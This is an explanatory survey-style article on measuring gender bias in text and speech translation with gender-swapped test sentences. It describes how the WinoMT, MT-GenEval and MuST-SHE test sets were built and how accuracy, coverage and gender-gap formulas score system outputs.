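# Measuring gender bias in translation and speech translation by swapping gender in test sentences

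## Why does translation force a choice of gender, and what can be swapped to test it?

Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic error in how software translates people's gender. For example, a system translates a woman's words as if a man had said them, or makes nurses female and engineers male regardless of what the original text indicates. A common way to measure this bias is to give a system two inputs that differ only in gender, called a swapped pair, and compare how well it translates each one. Researchers use this method to test both text translation and speech translation, which takes a recording of someone talking as input.

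Translation forces a choice of gender when the target language marks gender where the source language does not. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) includes in its test set a line from a public talk, "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", which either a woman or a man could say. In Italian, a woman would say "sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" and a man would say "sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". Standard Italian has no neutral ending for "born" here, so software that keeps the sentence's structure has to pick the feminine or masculine form, which adds a fact about the speaker that the English left out. In French, "born" also changes ("née" or "né"), but "j'ai grandi", for "brought up", is the same for everyone.

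### How languages mark gender

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish express gender in little more than a few word pairs, like the Finnish "sisko" (sister) and "veli" (brother). English, a notional-gender language, has such pairs too, along with the pronouns "he" and "she" and a few gendered job titles such as "actress". In grammatical-gender languages such as Italian, Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a gender class, and articles, adjectives and often verbs must agree with it. "She is a good friend" has one gendered word in English, none in Turkish ("o iyi bir arkadaş") and four in Spanish ("ella es una buena amiga"). Nouns for things also have grammatical gender (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French), but tests of gender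 bias count only words about people.

The two languages therefore often mark gender on different words. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde et al., 2022) gives the example "Having served his apprenticeship Crookall became a master painter". In English, only "his" shows that Crookall is a man. The paper's Spanish version has no word for "his" and marks gender on "maestro pintor" instead. To translate this correctly, a system has to connect "his" with the painter, a link between two mentions of the same person that linguists call coreference.

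Translation often forces a choice of gender, but sometimes the gender disappears. "Many of her short stories" and "many of his short stories" both become "muchos de sus relatos cortos" in Spanish. Currey and colleagues asked their translators not to add gender where it would sound unnatural. In the development part of their data, about 11% of the Italian and Spanish references (the human translations used as the standard of comparison) had no gender marking, although every English source had some.

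Translation into English can also force a choice of gender when the source language is genderless. The Finnish pronoun "hän" covers both "he" and "she". *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate both translated "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

### Inputs that settle the gender and inputs that leave it open

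*Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023) contrasts two sentences about a doctor. In "the doctor loves her job", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, so the German translation needs "die Ärztin", the feminine noun with its feminine article. "The doctor helps the nurse" doesn't indicate either person's gender. The doctor could be "Arzt" or "Ärztin" and the nurse "Krankenpfleger" or "Krankenschwester", so four combinations are acceptable. Human translators face the same difficulty. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and according to the 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues, translators into five grammatical-gender languages made the character either a man or a woman.

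Whether an input is open also depends on how much of the text the system receives. "Hasanova was the chief brigadier in 1970" is open on its own, but closed if the system also receives the previous sentence, which refers to Hasanova as "she". It can also depend on whether the input is text or speech. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, point out that the words of "I am a student" don't show the speaker's gender, as "she" does in "She is a student", but a speech system also receives the speaker's voice. A gender cue is anything in the input that shows a person's gender, such as a pronoun, a noun like "mother" or the sound of the speaker's voice.

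When the text contains a gender cue, one gender is right and researchers can count how often a system produces it. Without a cue, either gender is acceptable in a single sentence, so researchers have to look at the totals over many sentences. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in English sentences about occupations, then had three open language models translate the sentences into Italian. Where the output had a detectable gender, it was masculine in 75% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. This is the masculine default, a system's tendency to produce masculine forms when the cue is missing or has no effect.

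Stereotyping is a separate tendency to choose the gender that people commonly associate with an occupation. Manna and colleagues show two examples from ChatGPT, dated September 2025. It translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" in English as the feminine "la governante", and a farmer referred to as "she" as the masculine "il contadino". Stereotyping could explain both translations, while a masculine default could explain only the farmer.

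Translation systems can also use masculine forms for an occupation held mostly by women. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated sentences about occupations from Basque, which has no gendered pronouns, into Spanish and French. All fifteen systems favoured masculine forms, including Google Translate and two general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They overused the masculine most consistently for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women in the Basque labour statistics. Murillo and colleagues attribute part of this to convention, since Spanish and French use the masculine as their unmarked form. A masculine translation is therefore weaker evidence of bias when the source doesn't specify gender than when it contains "she".

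### Changing only the gender

A system's scores on sentences about women and sentences about men are hard to compare because the sentences differ in more than gender. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao et al., 2018) reports that in OntoNotes, a widely used collection of English texts, more than 80% of the people identified by a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title. A lower score on the sentences about women might therefore come from their subject matter or vocabulary.

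The counterfactual approach removes this difficulty by taking one sentence, changing the gender and holding the rest fixed. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, put the idea in a general form. Let each pair consist of a version *a* and a version *b* that differ only in gender, and let *s* be any score that a model's behaviour receives. The bias is then

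mean of *s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*) over all pairs,

and they read the result as the causal influence of gender on the model. In one of their examples, a language model gave "doctor" a log-probability of −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a". The word was about 5% more likely after "he", and since the two prompts were otherwise identical, the pronoun is the only candidate for the cause.

For the tasks that Lu and colleagues studied, an unbiased model should give the same outcome for both members of a pair. In translation, however, the gendered words should change, so a system that gives the same Italian for "he" and "she" has usually got one of them wrong. The success rate should be equal instead. If *s* is 1 when the output has the right gender and 0 when it does not, the mean above becomes the share of masculine cases the system gets right minus the share of feminine ones. Words unrelated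 to gender should also stay the same. If a verb or an adjective changes meaning when "he" becomes "she", the experimenter can attribute that to gender too, provided that the swap changed nothing else.

### The cue, the reference and the speaker

Researchers apply the idea at three different places, and the results answer different questions.

Researchers can swap the gender cue in the source sentence. Currey and colleagues pair "Her family moved to the midwest where she was educated" with a version that uses "his" and "he", so the French has to change from "elle a été éduquée" to "il a été éduqué". Later in the sentence, "nuns" becomes "monks", because gendered nouns are cues too. Such swaps show whether a system translates gender correctly as often for women as for men. Researchers can also compare general quality scores to see whether the translation as a whole is equally good for both.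 BLEU scores an output by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in the reference translation. chrF compares short runs of characters, so the Italian "nato" in place of "nata" still earns partial credit, whereas BLEU counts the whole word as a miss.

Researchers can instead leave the input alone and swap the gendered words in the reference. For each correct reference, Bentivogli and colleagues wrote a swapped reference, in which every word marked for the person's gender takes the opposite form. Suppose a woman says the Mumbai sentence and the system returns "sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". Four of the six words match the correct reference, and all six match the swapped one. Because the two references differ only in gender, this two-word gap measures gender separately from the rest of the translation's quality. Bentivogli and colleagues note that earlier work had swapped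 only pronouns, while they swapped any part of speech that carries gender. The method shows which gender the output has but not what caused it, because the system received only one input.

In speech translation, the speaker can also be swapped, and the effect depends on the system's design. A cascade transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, while a direct system translates from the audio without an intermediate transcript. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, use the example "I've never been there", which in Italian is "non ci sono mai stata" when a woman says it and "non ci sono mai stato" when a man does. In a cascade, changing the voice can affect the translation only through transcription errors, because the transcript is otherwise the same. A direct system has access to the voice and may use it to choose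 the gendered form.

Developers can also supply the speaker's gender as a label alongside the audio or transcript. Playing the same words in another voice tests whether the sound determines the gender of the output. Changing the label while keeping the same recording tests whether the label does. The distinction matters in practice because, as Gaido and colleagues warn, voice is an unsuitable guide to gender for some users, such as transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. Swapping the voice is also less controlled than swapping a pronoun. Conti and colleagues list pitch, resonance, voice quality and speech rate among the features that tend to differ between women's and men's speech, and a second speaker may change all of them at once.

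### Early history

Complaints about gender in machine translation are older than the tests. According to the 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues, a manual study of English–German translation described the problem in 2004, and in 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger reported that a commercial system had called her "he" throughout an interview that contained several feminine references to her. Large-scale tests began in 2018. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates and colleagues, 2018) filled simple templates such as "he/she is an engineer" with about a thousand occupations in twelve genderless languages and used Google Translate to translate them into English. Masculine pronouns dominated by more than employment figures could explain, although sentences from Basque were translated with a neutral pronoun more often than with a masculine one. In the same year, several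 groups used pronoun swaps to test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues and, separately, Rudinger and colleagues published test sets for it, and Lu and colleagues applied their paired measure to it. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) combined those two test sets into WinoMT, the first large multilingual translation test of this kind. In 2020, Bentivogli and colleagues extended the field to speech with MuST-SHE, which drew on recorded talks. A review by Savoldi and colleagues of the literature up to the end of 2024 found 133 papers on gender in automatic translation, of which seven dealt with speech and 105 treated gender as either masculine or feminine.

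## How are the paired test sets built?

To make swapped pairs, researchers either write template sentences in which only one pronoun has to change, or take natural sentences and change every gendered word. WinoMT uses templates, while MT-GenEval uses sentences from Wikipedia and MuST-SHE uses sentences from recorded talks.

### Template sentences with one changed pronoun

WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences, each with a pronoun that refers to a person, usually someone identified by occupation. Stanovsky and colleagues built it by combining two coreference test sets, with 3,168 sentences from WinoBias and 720 from Winogender. One is "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen." Here "she" refers to the baker. A coreference system passes by linking the two words, and a system translating into Spanish passes by writing "la panadera", the feminine form. The sentence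 doesn't show the janitor's gender, so WinoMT scores only the baker. WinoMT has no reference translations. The scoring software finds the one annotated person in the output and checks that word's gender.

Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias from 40 occupations, two to a sentence, and two templates. The janitor sentence follows this one:

[person 1] [interacts with] [person 2] [conjunction] [pronoun] [circumstances]

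Only knowledge of the world settles who "she" is here, since grammar would allow either person. The other template is easier:

[person 1] [interacts with] [person 2] and then [interacts with] [pronoun] for [circumstances]

In "The counselor asked the guard a few questions and praised her", "her" must refer to the guard, because a reference to the counselor would require "herself". Zhao and colleagues included two versions of every sentence, one with a masculine pronoun and one with a feminine pronoun.

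They also used US employment statistics to label each sentence pro-stereotypical if its pronoun matches the majority gender in the occupation, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. Because the cutoff is 50%, the labels are reliable for occupations with a large majority of one gender but close to arbitrary for those near an even split. A male editor (52% of editors were women) counts as just as anti-stereotypical as a male secretary (95%), and a female salesperson (48%) as just as anti-stereotypical as a female carpenter (2%).

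Each sentence in Winogender, by Rudinger and colleagues, mentions one person by occupation and a second person either specifically ("the passenger") or as "someone". In one example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she/he/they knew it was too late", and the pronoun refers to the paramedic. In the paired sentence, the ending changes to "was/were already dead", and the pronoun refers to the passenger. Sixty occupations, two endings, two kinds of second person and three pronouns make 720 sentences. Rudinger and colleagues asked ten online workers who the pronoun referred to in each sentence, and the majority chose the intended person in all but two, both of which contained "they".

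WinoMT as a whole therefore has 3,648 sentences with "he" or "she" in some form, split almost evenly, and 240 with "they".

WinoMT was published as a list of sentences, with standard scores totalled over the whole list, and the pairing came later. The WinoBias part also exists as a pro-stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical set of 1,584 sentences each, and Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) matched the sentences of the two sets in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*. For example, "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" is pro-stereotypical, and the same sentence with "he" is its anti-stereotypical partner. A system that translates both correctly into Italian writes "la bibliotecaria" for the first and "il bibliotecario" for the second. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) counted 1,582 such pairs in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation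 in MT*. The two sets add up to exactly the 3,168 sentences from WinoBias, so the pairs appear to leave out Winogender.

Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about a librarian also makes the sentence go against a gender stereotype, while the same change for a carpenter makes it fit one. A single pair therefore cannot show whether a system is biased toward men or toward the stereotype, so researchers have to average over both kinds of occupation or report them separately.

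Leaving out Winogender also avoids some known faults. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found typing errors and twin templates that were not parallel. For example, one counselor template begins "The counselor disclosed to the patient" and its twin begins "The patient disclosed to the counselor", so a system could pick the right person from word order without using the end of the sentence. The 120 templates also use pronoun forms unevenly, with 89 subject pronouns such as "she", 27 possessives and only four object pronouns such as "him". When Gautam and colleagues repaired the templates and added the missing forms, the scores of nine coreference models fell by ten points on average. Some of that drop comes from the added sentences rather than the repairs, because every model found object pronouns hardest. The faults matter for scores on all 3,888 WinoMT sentences, but probably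 not for scores on the 1,582 pairs.

### A third version with "they"

Manna and colleagues made the "they" sentences for their earlier 2026 paper on gender disambiguation by changing the pronouns in WinoMT and adjusting the verbs to match. "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" became "because they needed to cut their hair". Researchers can compare how often a system translates "developer" as masculine in the "they", "he" and "she" versions to see how far a pronoun moves the system from its default.

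This version changes slightly more than the gender, because "they" can also be plural. Gautam and colleagues call singular "they" their biggest source of ambiguity in writing templates. For example, if an advisor and a student meet to discuss "their future", the phrase could mean a future together. In the hairdresser sentence, a system could also take "they" to mean both people. This probably has little effect on the results, since the count covers only the gender of "developer", and a plural "they" gives no information about that either. A larger limitation is that the neutral set treats "they" as missing information. For someone whose pronoun is "they", a masculine or feminine translation could well be wrong, and the set has no way to record that.

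### Wikipedia sentences rewritten by hand

Currey and colleagues at Amazon built MT-GenEval for translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They wanted sentences that people had actually written, with more kinds of gendered words than a template allows.

Software first searched Wikipedia for sentences containing words from a list of gendered terms, and kept the two preceding sentences as well, to bring in gendered words that were not on the list. Annotators then read the candidates and applied three conditions:

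- The segment mentions at least one person whose gender is unambiguous.
- It mentions nobody of a different gender.
- It contains no first names.

Each segment may refer to people of only one gender, so an annotator can swap every gendered word without working out who each one refers to. First names are banned because a system may associate "Mary" with women whatever the pronoun is. Surnames are allowed, as in "Blacket accepted £50 in full settlement of the fees due to him". In the feminine version, "him" becomes "her", and "ihm" in the German translation becomes "ihr".

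People wrote these counterfactual versions, with instructions to change every unambiguous reference to gender and nothing else. Professional translators then translated each original from scratch. For the counterfactual, they corrected an existing translation, a method called post-editing, while looking at both English versions. This keeps the two reference translations identical apart from gender. Two translators working separately might have written "éduquée" for her and "instruit" for him. Because the scoring relies on the words that differ between the references, it would have treated that choice of vocabulary as a sign of gender.

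The test set has 600 segments (300 pairs) for each target language. Every segment has gendered words in both the source and the reference. At each step, a female annotator did half of the work and a male annotator did the other half, and professional reviewers checked the results.

Errors still got through. In one example from Currey and colleagues, the source sentence began "Pekgul trained as a nurse" and later referred to Pekgul as "she". The annotator who wrote the masculine version changed the pronouns but also changed "nurse" to "male nurse", which was against the instructions because "nurse" has no gender in English. Currey and colleagues think the change reflects a subtle assumption that nurses are women unless someone says otherwise.

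The slip also makes the pair unreliable for measuring bias. The masculine version has a cue attached directly to the noun that the translation must mark for gender, while the feminine version has only its pronouns. A system that ignored pronouns could still translate "male nurse" correctly, which would raise its masculine accuracy for a reason unrelated to how it treats men and women. Currey and colleagues warn that the data may contain other annotator errors but don't estimate how many.

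MT-GenEval also has a separate contextual subset. Its sentences mention one person by profession and contain no gendered words, so the gender comes from the one or two sentences before. For example, "The librarian is then run over by a car" follows a sentence that refers to the librarian as "him", so the correct Spanish is "el bibliotecario". Translators also wrote a contrasting reference with "la bibliotecaria", but there is no matching English version about a woman. The subset contains 550 sentences about women and 550 different sentences about men, balanced across stereotypically female, stereotypically male and neutral professions. Scores on this subset measure something different from scores on the 300 pairs, and readers can't tell which scores a paper reports if it cites only "MT-GenEval".

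### Recorded talks with a swapped reference

MuST-SHE also leaves the input unchanged. Bentivogli and colleagues drew it from MuST-C, a collection of TED talks with audio, English transcripts and human translations. The English–Italian part has 1,062 segments and the English–French part has 1,074, from a total of 273 speakers. The team added a Spanish part in April 2020.

The researchers first studied 2,500 sentence pairs by hand to see how gender appears in the translations. From this they wrote search patterns for gender agreement, supported by lists of more than a thousand English occupation nouns and of adjectives that describe people. They checked the results and kept a segment only if at least one gender-neutral English word had become masculine or feminine in the translation. They then chose segments to roughly balance masculine and feminine forms, and male and female speakers. Finally,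 they checked that each recording matched its text.

The segments fall into two categories, according to where the gender cue is.

In Category 1, the speakers talk about themselves and their words do not show their gender, so the only cue is the voice. For example, a male speaker says "I myself was one of them", and the Italian reference translation is "io stesso ero uno di loro". For a female speaker, it would be "io stessa ero una di loro". The Italian part has 560 such segments and the French part has 612.

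In Category 2, a pronoun, a noun such as "mom", or a name in the segment indicates the gender. The Italian part has 502 such segments and the French part has 462. First names, which MT-GenEval excludes, count as cues here. In one segment, a woman describes the inventor Dean Kamen as "one of the great DIY innovators", and both "Dean" and a later "his" show that the Italian should be "innovatori", not "innovatrici". In about half of Category 2, the speaker and the person spoken of differ in gender, so a system that infers gender from the speaker's voice will choose the wrong gender.

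In the swapped references, the team changed only the gendered words that translate a neutral English word, and left alone the words whose English source is itself gendered. This sometimes makes the sentence ungrammatical. For example, a man says "She'd get together with two of her dearest friends, these older women". The correct Italian has "care amiche" for the friends and "queste signore anziane" for the older women. The swapped reference has "cari amici" and "questi signore anziani", with masculine words on both sides of the feminine noun "signore" ("ladies"). The error doesn't matter because the swapped reference is used only for comparison with a system's output.

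One linguist annotated the whole set and a second repeated the work independently. They agreed on the category of every Category 1 segment and almost every Category 2 segment, and the team removed the few exceptions. On the swapped references they disagreed in about 11% of cases, always because one of them had missed a word or changed one wrongly, and they settled each case once they saw it. The rule was therefore clear but hard to apply without slips. A slip has a large effect because a segment contains fewer than two gendered words on average. If an annotator overlooks one, it stays the same in both references and cannot help distinguish a right translation from a wrong one.

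### Why software did not do the swapping

In English, a program can make most of the swaps with a word list. Zhao and colleagues asked online workers to rewrite gendered phrases for the opposite gender and derived rules from the answers, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". They used the rules to make extra training data. The main complication was "her", which becomes "him" in "I saw her" and "his" in "her book", so the program had to identify the part of speech first.

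Swapping gender is harder in languages with grammatical gender, because changing one word forces changes in others. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, give the Spanish example "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled). For a woman, four of the six words change, giving "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta". In Hebrew, some verbs would have to change too. Their program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, predicts which other words must change, and generates the new forms.

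The program produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, judged against sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. These figures overstate how well it changes gender, because most words in a sentence need no change. Of the words whose gender had to change, it changed about 74% in Spanish and 63% in Hebrew. It had particular trouble with phrases like "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer). Two nouns joined by "and" can refer to two people of different genders, and the program could not detect that both nouns here referred to the same man. It could therefore change "ingeniero" and leave "escritor" as it was.

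For translation, the program has to change the gender of the same person in both languages. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, wanted gender-swapped training data but judged a robust method to be beyond the scope of their paper. As a rough substitute, they swapped gendered words in the English using a word list, then had an existing system translate the results. After further training on this data, the share of WinoMT sentences with the right gender rose from 60.1% to 63.0% in German and from 49.6% to 53.7% in Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.1% in Hebrew. Training on the same kind of sentences without swapping brought Spanish to 53.0%, so the swap contributed little there. The system that produced the translations was already biased toward masculine forms, so the new data was too.

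Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, tried that shortcut at Microsoft and also found it inferior. Instead, they swapped gender on each side separately, using a word list for English and the program by Zmigrod and colleagues for French, Spanish and Italian. To keep the task easy, they accepted only short English sentences with one gendered pronoun, one occupation and no proper names. They still had to add rules for articles, which the program often missed in French and Italian, and a dictionary for occupations.

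Some of the remaining errors paired English "she" with French "il", meaning "he". In "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing", the English program changed "he" to "she", while the French program changed the client to "la cliente" but kept "il". In "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling", the English program again changed "he" to "she", while the French program kept "il" and made the reporter a woman instead. After training on such data, the French system started to translate "she" as "il", an error that Naik and colleagues did not see in the original system.

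A few faulty pairs may be tolerable in training data, but in a test set each one causes a correct translation to be scored as wrong, or a wrong one as correct. This is a good reason for MT-GenEval and MuST-SHE to have used people. The programs described here are several years old, and a current language model would probably make fewer agreement errors. But using one to write the references would bring back the problem Saunders and Byrne ran into, because a model with a masculine default would be helping to write the answers for a test of that default.

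### What templates and natural sentences control

The test sets differ most in whether they compare women and men on the same sentences.

| Test set | Sentences | What is swapped | Same sentences for women and men? | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoMT pairs | Templates | Pronoun in the source | Yes | 1,582 pairs |
| MT-GenEval, counterfactual test set | Wikipedia | All gendered words in source and reference | Yes | 300 pairs per target language |
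| MT-GenEval, contextual | Wikipedia | Gendered words in the reference | No | 1,100 segments |
| MuST-SHE | TED talks | Gendered words in the reference | No | 1,062 (Italian), 1,074 (French) |

Templates give the tightest control. Only the pronoun changes, and every occupation has a stereotype label. They also need no reference translations, so researchers can add a language without hiring translators. But they cover a narrow range. The WinoMT pairs test only one cue, the pronoun, and only on occupation nouns, and they include no speakers describing themselves in the first person. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledged that synthetic sentences might introduce artificial biases and that a system could easily be fitted to the test.

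Later work supports the second worry. Saunders and Byrne further trained their systems on 388 sentences of the form "The engineer finished her work", and WinoMT accuracy in German rose from 60.1% to 78.3%. Memorised vocabulary doesn't explain the whole gain, because a version of the training set without any of WinoMT's occupations still raised German accuracy to 71.2%. But a sentence with one person in it cannot teach a system which of two people a pronoun refers to. When Naik and colleagues gave their retrained French systems a sentence about a hairdresser who shouted at a driver "because she crashed the car", the systems made both people women. WinoMT checks only the driver, so it counts this translation as correct. Naik and colleagues often saw this error in all three of their languages, and suspected that the systems were following the pronoun's gender.

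Templates can also exaggerate bias, because their writers leave out most of the other clues that ordinary text supplies. Zhao and colleagues tested a neural coreference system on WinoBias, and it scored 21 points higher on pro-stereotypical than on anti-stereotypical sentences of the harder template. On ordinary text, the same system scored 66.4 before an automatic gender swap and 65.9 after it. The two results are not directly comparable, because the score on ordinary text also covers many mentions unrelated to gender, which dilutes any effect. But they suggest that a large gap on templates need not mean an equally large gap on ordinary text.

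MT-GenEval uses natural sentences, which have that variety, and keeps the content the same within each pair. However, it has fewer pairs, and the people rewriting the sentences may introduce errors such as "male nurse". One sentence in each pair also comes from Wikipedia and may have been in a system's training data, while the other is new. If most of the original sentences were about men, this exposure would favour the masculine versions.

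MuST-SHE has the most natural material but gives researchers the least control over it. Each correct reference and its gender-swapped version have the same content, so researchers can compare an output with both to see whether it is closer to the right gender or the wrong one. The content does vary when researchers compare results for women and men, because those segments come from different talks on different subjects. Using equal numbers of each reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

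The filters that make swapping possible also exclude a common difficulty of real text, which is sentences that mention people of different genders. The second person in a WinoBias sentence has no stated gender, and MT-GenEval rejects any segment that mentions both a woman and a man. A system could therefore do well on both test sets by giving everyone in a sentence the same gender.

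## How is the output scored, and how is the gender gap calculated?

Researchers first decide whether each output presents the person as a man or a woman, then combine the results for the two genders into a single gap. Both steps involve choices. The same translations can have a gap of 17 or 25 points, depending on which words the researchers count.

### Finding the gender of the output

WinoMT has no reference translations, so Stanovsky and colleagues take the gender from the output. A program called fast_align matches each English word to a word in the translation, which locates the translation of, say, "the baker". For most of the languages, a morphological analyser, a program that identifies grammatical features of words, then determines that word's gender. For Arabic, the researchers just look for the letter ta marbuta, which marks feminine nouns.

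To check this method, Stanovsky and colleagues took 100 translations for each system and language and asked two native speakers to mark the gender of the person in each. The software agreed with the human annotations 87% of the time on average, and more than 85% of the time for every system and language. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often, 90% of the time, because some translations were too incoherent to mark consistently.

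Errors in this step shrink the measured gap if they affect both genders equally. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% for men and 60% for women, and the software labels 10% of all outputs as the opposite gender. The measured accuracies are then 74% and 58%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16.

Other errors affect only one gender. According to Stanovsky and colleagues, the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and the French "soldat" (soldier) have no feminine form, so a system loses a point for using the normal word for a woman but gains one for using it for a man. In Hebrew, the masculine and feminine words for "baker" are spelled the same without vowel marks, and in French and Italian the shortened article "l'" is the same for both genders. Here the software has to guess the gender or assign none.

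When the software can't classify an output, it labels it "unknown", which counts as an error. In their March 2026 paper, Manna and colleagues report that the share of unknown outputs in Italian ranged from 9.4% for Llama2, a general-purpose language model, to 12.8% for TowerInstruct, a version of Llama2 with further training for translation. TowerInstruct's total error rate was 41.4%, so about three in ten of its errors were unknown outputs. Some were bad translations that left the person out, and others may have been good. Manna and colleagues note that their qualitative conclusions would hold even if all the unknown outputs were correct.

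*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) reports more unknown outputs for translations from German than earlier studies did, probably because fast_align struggled with the structure of German sentences. Kappl therefore warns that the systems' real accuracy may be higher than reported.

WinoMT's overall accuracy must also include the 240 sentences with "they" and count all of them as wrong, because the reported figures don't fit together otherwise. Llama2's masculine accuracy was 80.8% and its feminine accuracy 23.3%, which average about 52%, yet its overall accuracy was 48.9%. A system that translated every "he" and "she" correctly would then score 93.8% overall, although its masculine and feminine accuracy would both be 100%.

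As recently as November 2026, Manna and colleagues applied the method to the WinoMT pairs in four target languages. They found that the article and the noun had the same gender in 97% to 100% of cases, so it rarely matters which of the two the software reads.

With MuST-SHE's two references, researchers can look for particular words instead. For each annotated word, the software checks whether the output contains the correct form, such as "nata", or the swapped form, "nato". Let *C* be the number of annotated words that appear in the correct gender, *W* the number that appear in the wrong gender, and *N* the number that appear in neither. Bentivogli and colleagues defined accuracy over all annotated words:

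accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *N*)

Each annotated word can be matched only once, so a system gains nothing by repeating it. Gaido and colleagues later split this into two numbers:

coverage = (*C* + *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *N*)

accuracy over covered words = *C* / (*C* + *W*)

Multiplying the two measures gives the original accuracy. Reporting them separately shows whether a low score comes from the wrong gender or from different vocabulary. An accuracy below 50% over covered words means that the system chose the wrong gender more often than the right one. *Test Suites Task* (2023), an evaluation for that year's Conference on Machine Translation, used the same two measures.

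For MT-GenEval, Currey and colleagues score whole segments. They list the words that occur in the opposite-gender reference but not in the correct reference. An output counts as wrong if it contains any of these words, and as correct otherwise. On the 300 swapped pairs, a pair counts as correct only if both outputs are correct.

To test this rule, two professional translators per language judged three commercial systems' translations of 600 segments from the contextual subset. The F-score, which is 1 when the rule and the human judgements match perfectly, ranged from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish. WinoMT's 87% agreement is a different measure, so comparing the numbers doesn't show which method is better. The human judgements were less reliable in Hindi, Russian and French, where the translators agreed poorly with each other when rating the correct reference translations.

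The rule has no such validation on the swapped pairs, so there is the least evidence for the scores in the part of MT-GenEval that controls content best. Currey and colleagues tried to collect human judgements for these pairs, but the annotators disagreed too much for the results to be usable. They think the task is difficult and annotators need more training.

### Scoring one sentence by hand

Cabrera and Niehues give an example that shows how the methods differ. A woman says that she felt alienated, intimidated and judged. The correct French reference has "isolée", "intimidée" and "jugée", and the swapped reference has "isolé", "intimidé" and "jugé". The system outputs "isolée", "intimidé" and "condamnée".

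Under the MuST-SHE method, "isolée" is right and "intimidé" is wrong. "Condamnée" (condemned) is correctly feminine but is not scored because it appears in neither reference. Coverage is two out of three, accuracy over covered words is 50%, and accuracy over all annotated words is 33%. Under the MT-GenEval rule, the whole segment is wrong because it contains "intimidé".

Now suppose the system had written "isolée", "intimidée" and "condamné". The masculine "condamné" is an error, but neither method detects it, because the references contain only forms of "jugée" for that word. Accuracy over covered words is 100%, and the segment passes the MT-GenEval rule.

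A translation that used only masculine synonyms, such as "exclu", "effrayé" and "condamné", would contain no covered words and would also pass the MT-GenEval rule. An empty output would pass too. Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their metric is unreliable when a system uses synonyms that the references lack.

WinoMT uses a morphological analyser, which could recognise "condamné" as masculine without a reference translation. This is the main advantage of its approach, although it checks only one person per sentence.

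Correct translations can also go unscored when they use synonyms. Gaido and colleagues read the outputs of three speech translation systems for 100 segments to see why so many annotated words were missing. About a third of the missing words came from bad translations. In the other two thirds, the output was fluent and accurate but worded differently from the reference. When a woman said "I was elected", the reference had "eletta", and two systems wrote "selezionata", which is also feminine but was not scored. The third wrote the masculine "eletto", which counted as wrong. Some outputs avoided marking gender. For "paralyzed me", the reference had the feminine "paralizzata", but the systems wrote "mi paralizzò", which is the same for a man or a woman.

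Some newer studies use a language model as the judge. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), models read a sentence and its translation and label the translation as gendered or neutral. On 1,000 translations with human labels, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 85%. Such a judge could handle "condamné", since it doesn't have to match a fixed word. But these results don't establish how well the models can tell correct gender from incorrect gender. A judge might also have the same bias as the system it is scoring.

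### Formulas for the gap

The simplest formula is the one that "gender gap" means here unless another is named:

gender gap = masculine accuracy − feminine accuracy

WinoMT has its own measure, ΔG, which uses F1 scores in place of accuracies. For the masculine, precision is the share of masculine outputs that should be masculine, and recall is the share of masculine sentences that the system makes masculine. Recall is therefore the same as masculine accuracy. F1 combines the two:

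F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ΔG = masculine F1 − feminine F1

ΔG is usually much smaller than the accuracy gap. For example, a system might translate 100 masculine and 100 feminine sentences and get the gender right in 80 of the masculine and 60 of the feminine ones. If every output has a clear gender, the system produces 120 masculine outputs, of which 80 are right, and 80 feminine outputs, of which 60 are right. Masculine F1 is 72.7% and feminine F1 is 66.7%, so ΔG is 6.1 points, while the accuracy gap is 20 points. High precision partly offsets low recall for feminine forms, because a system that seldom uses them is usually right when it does.

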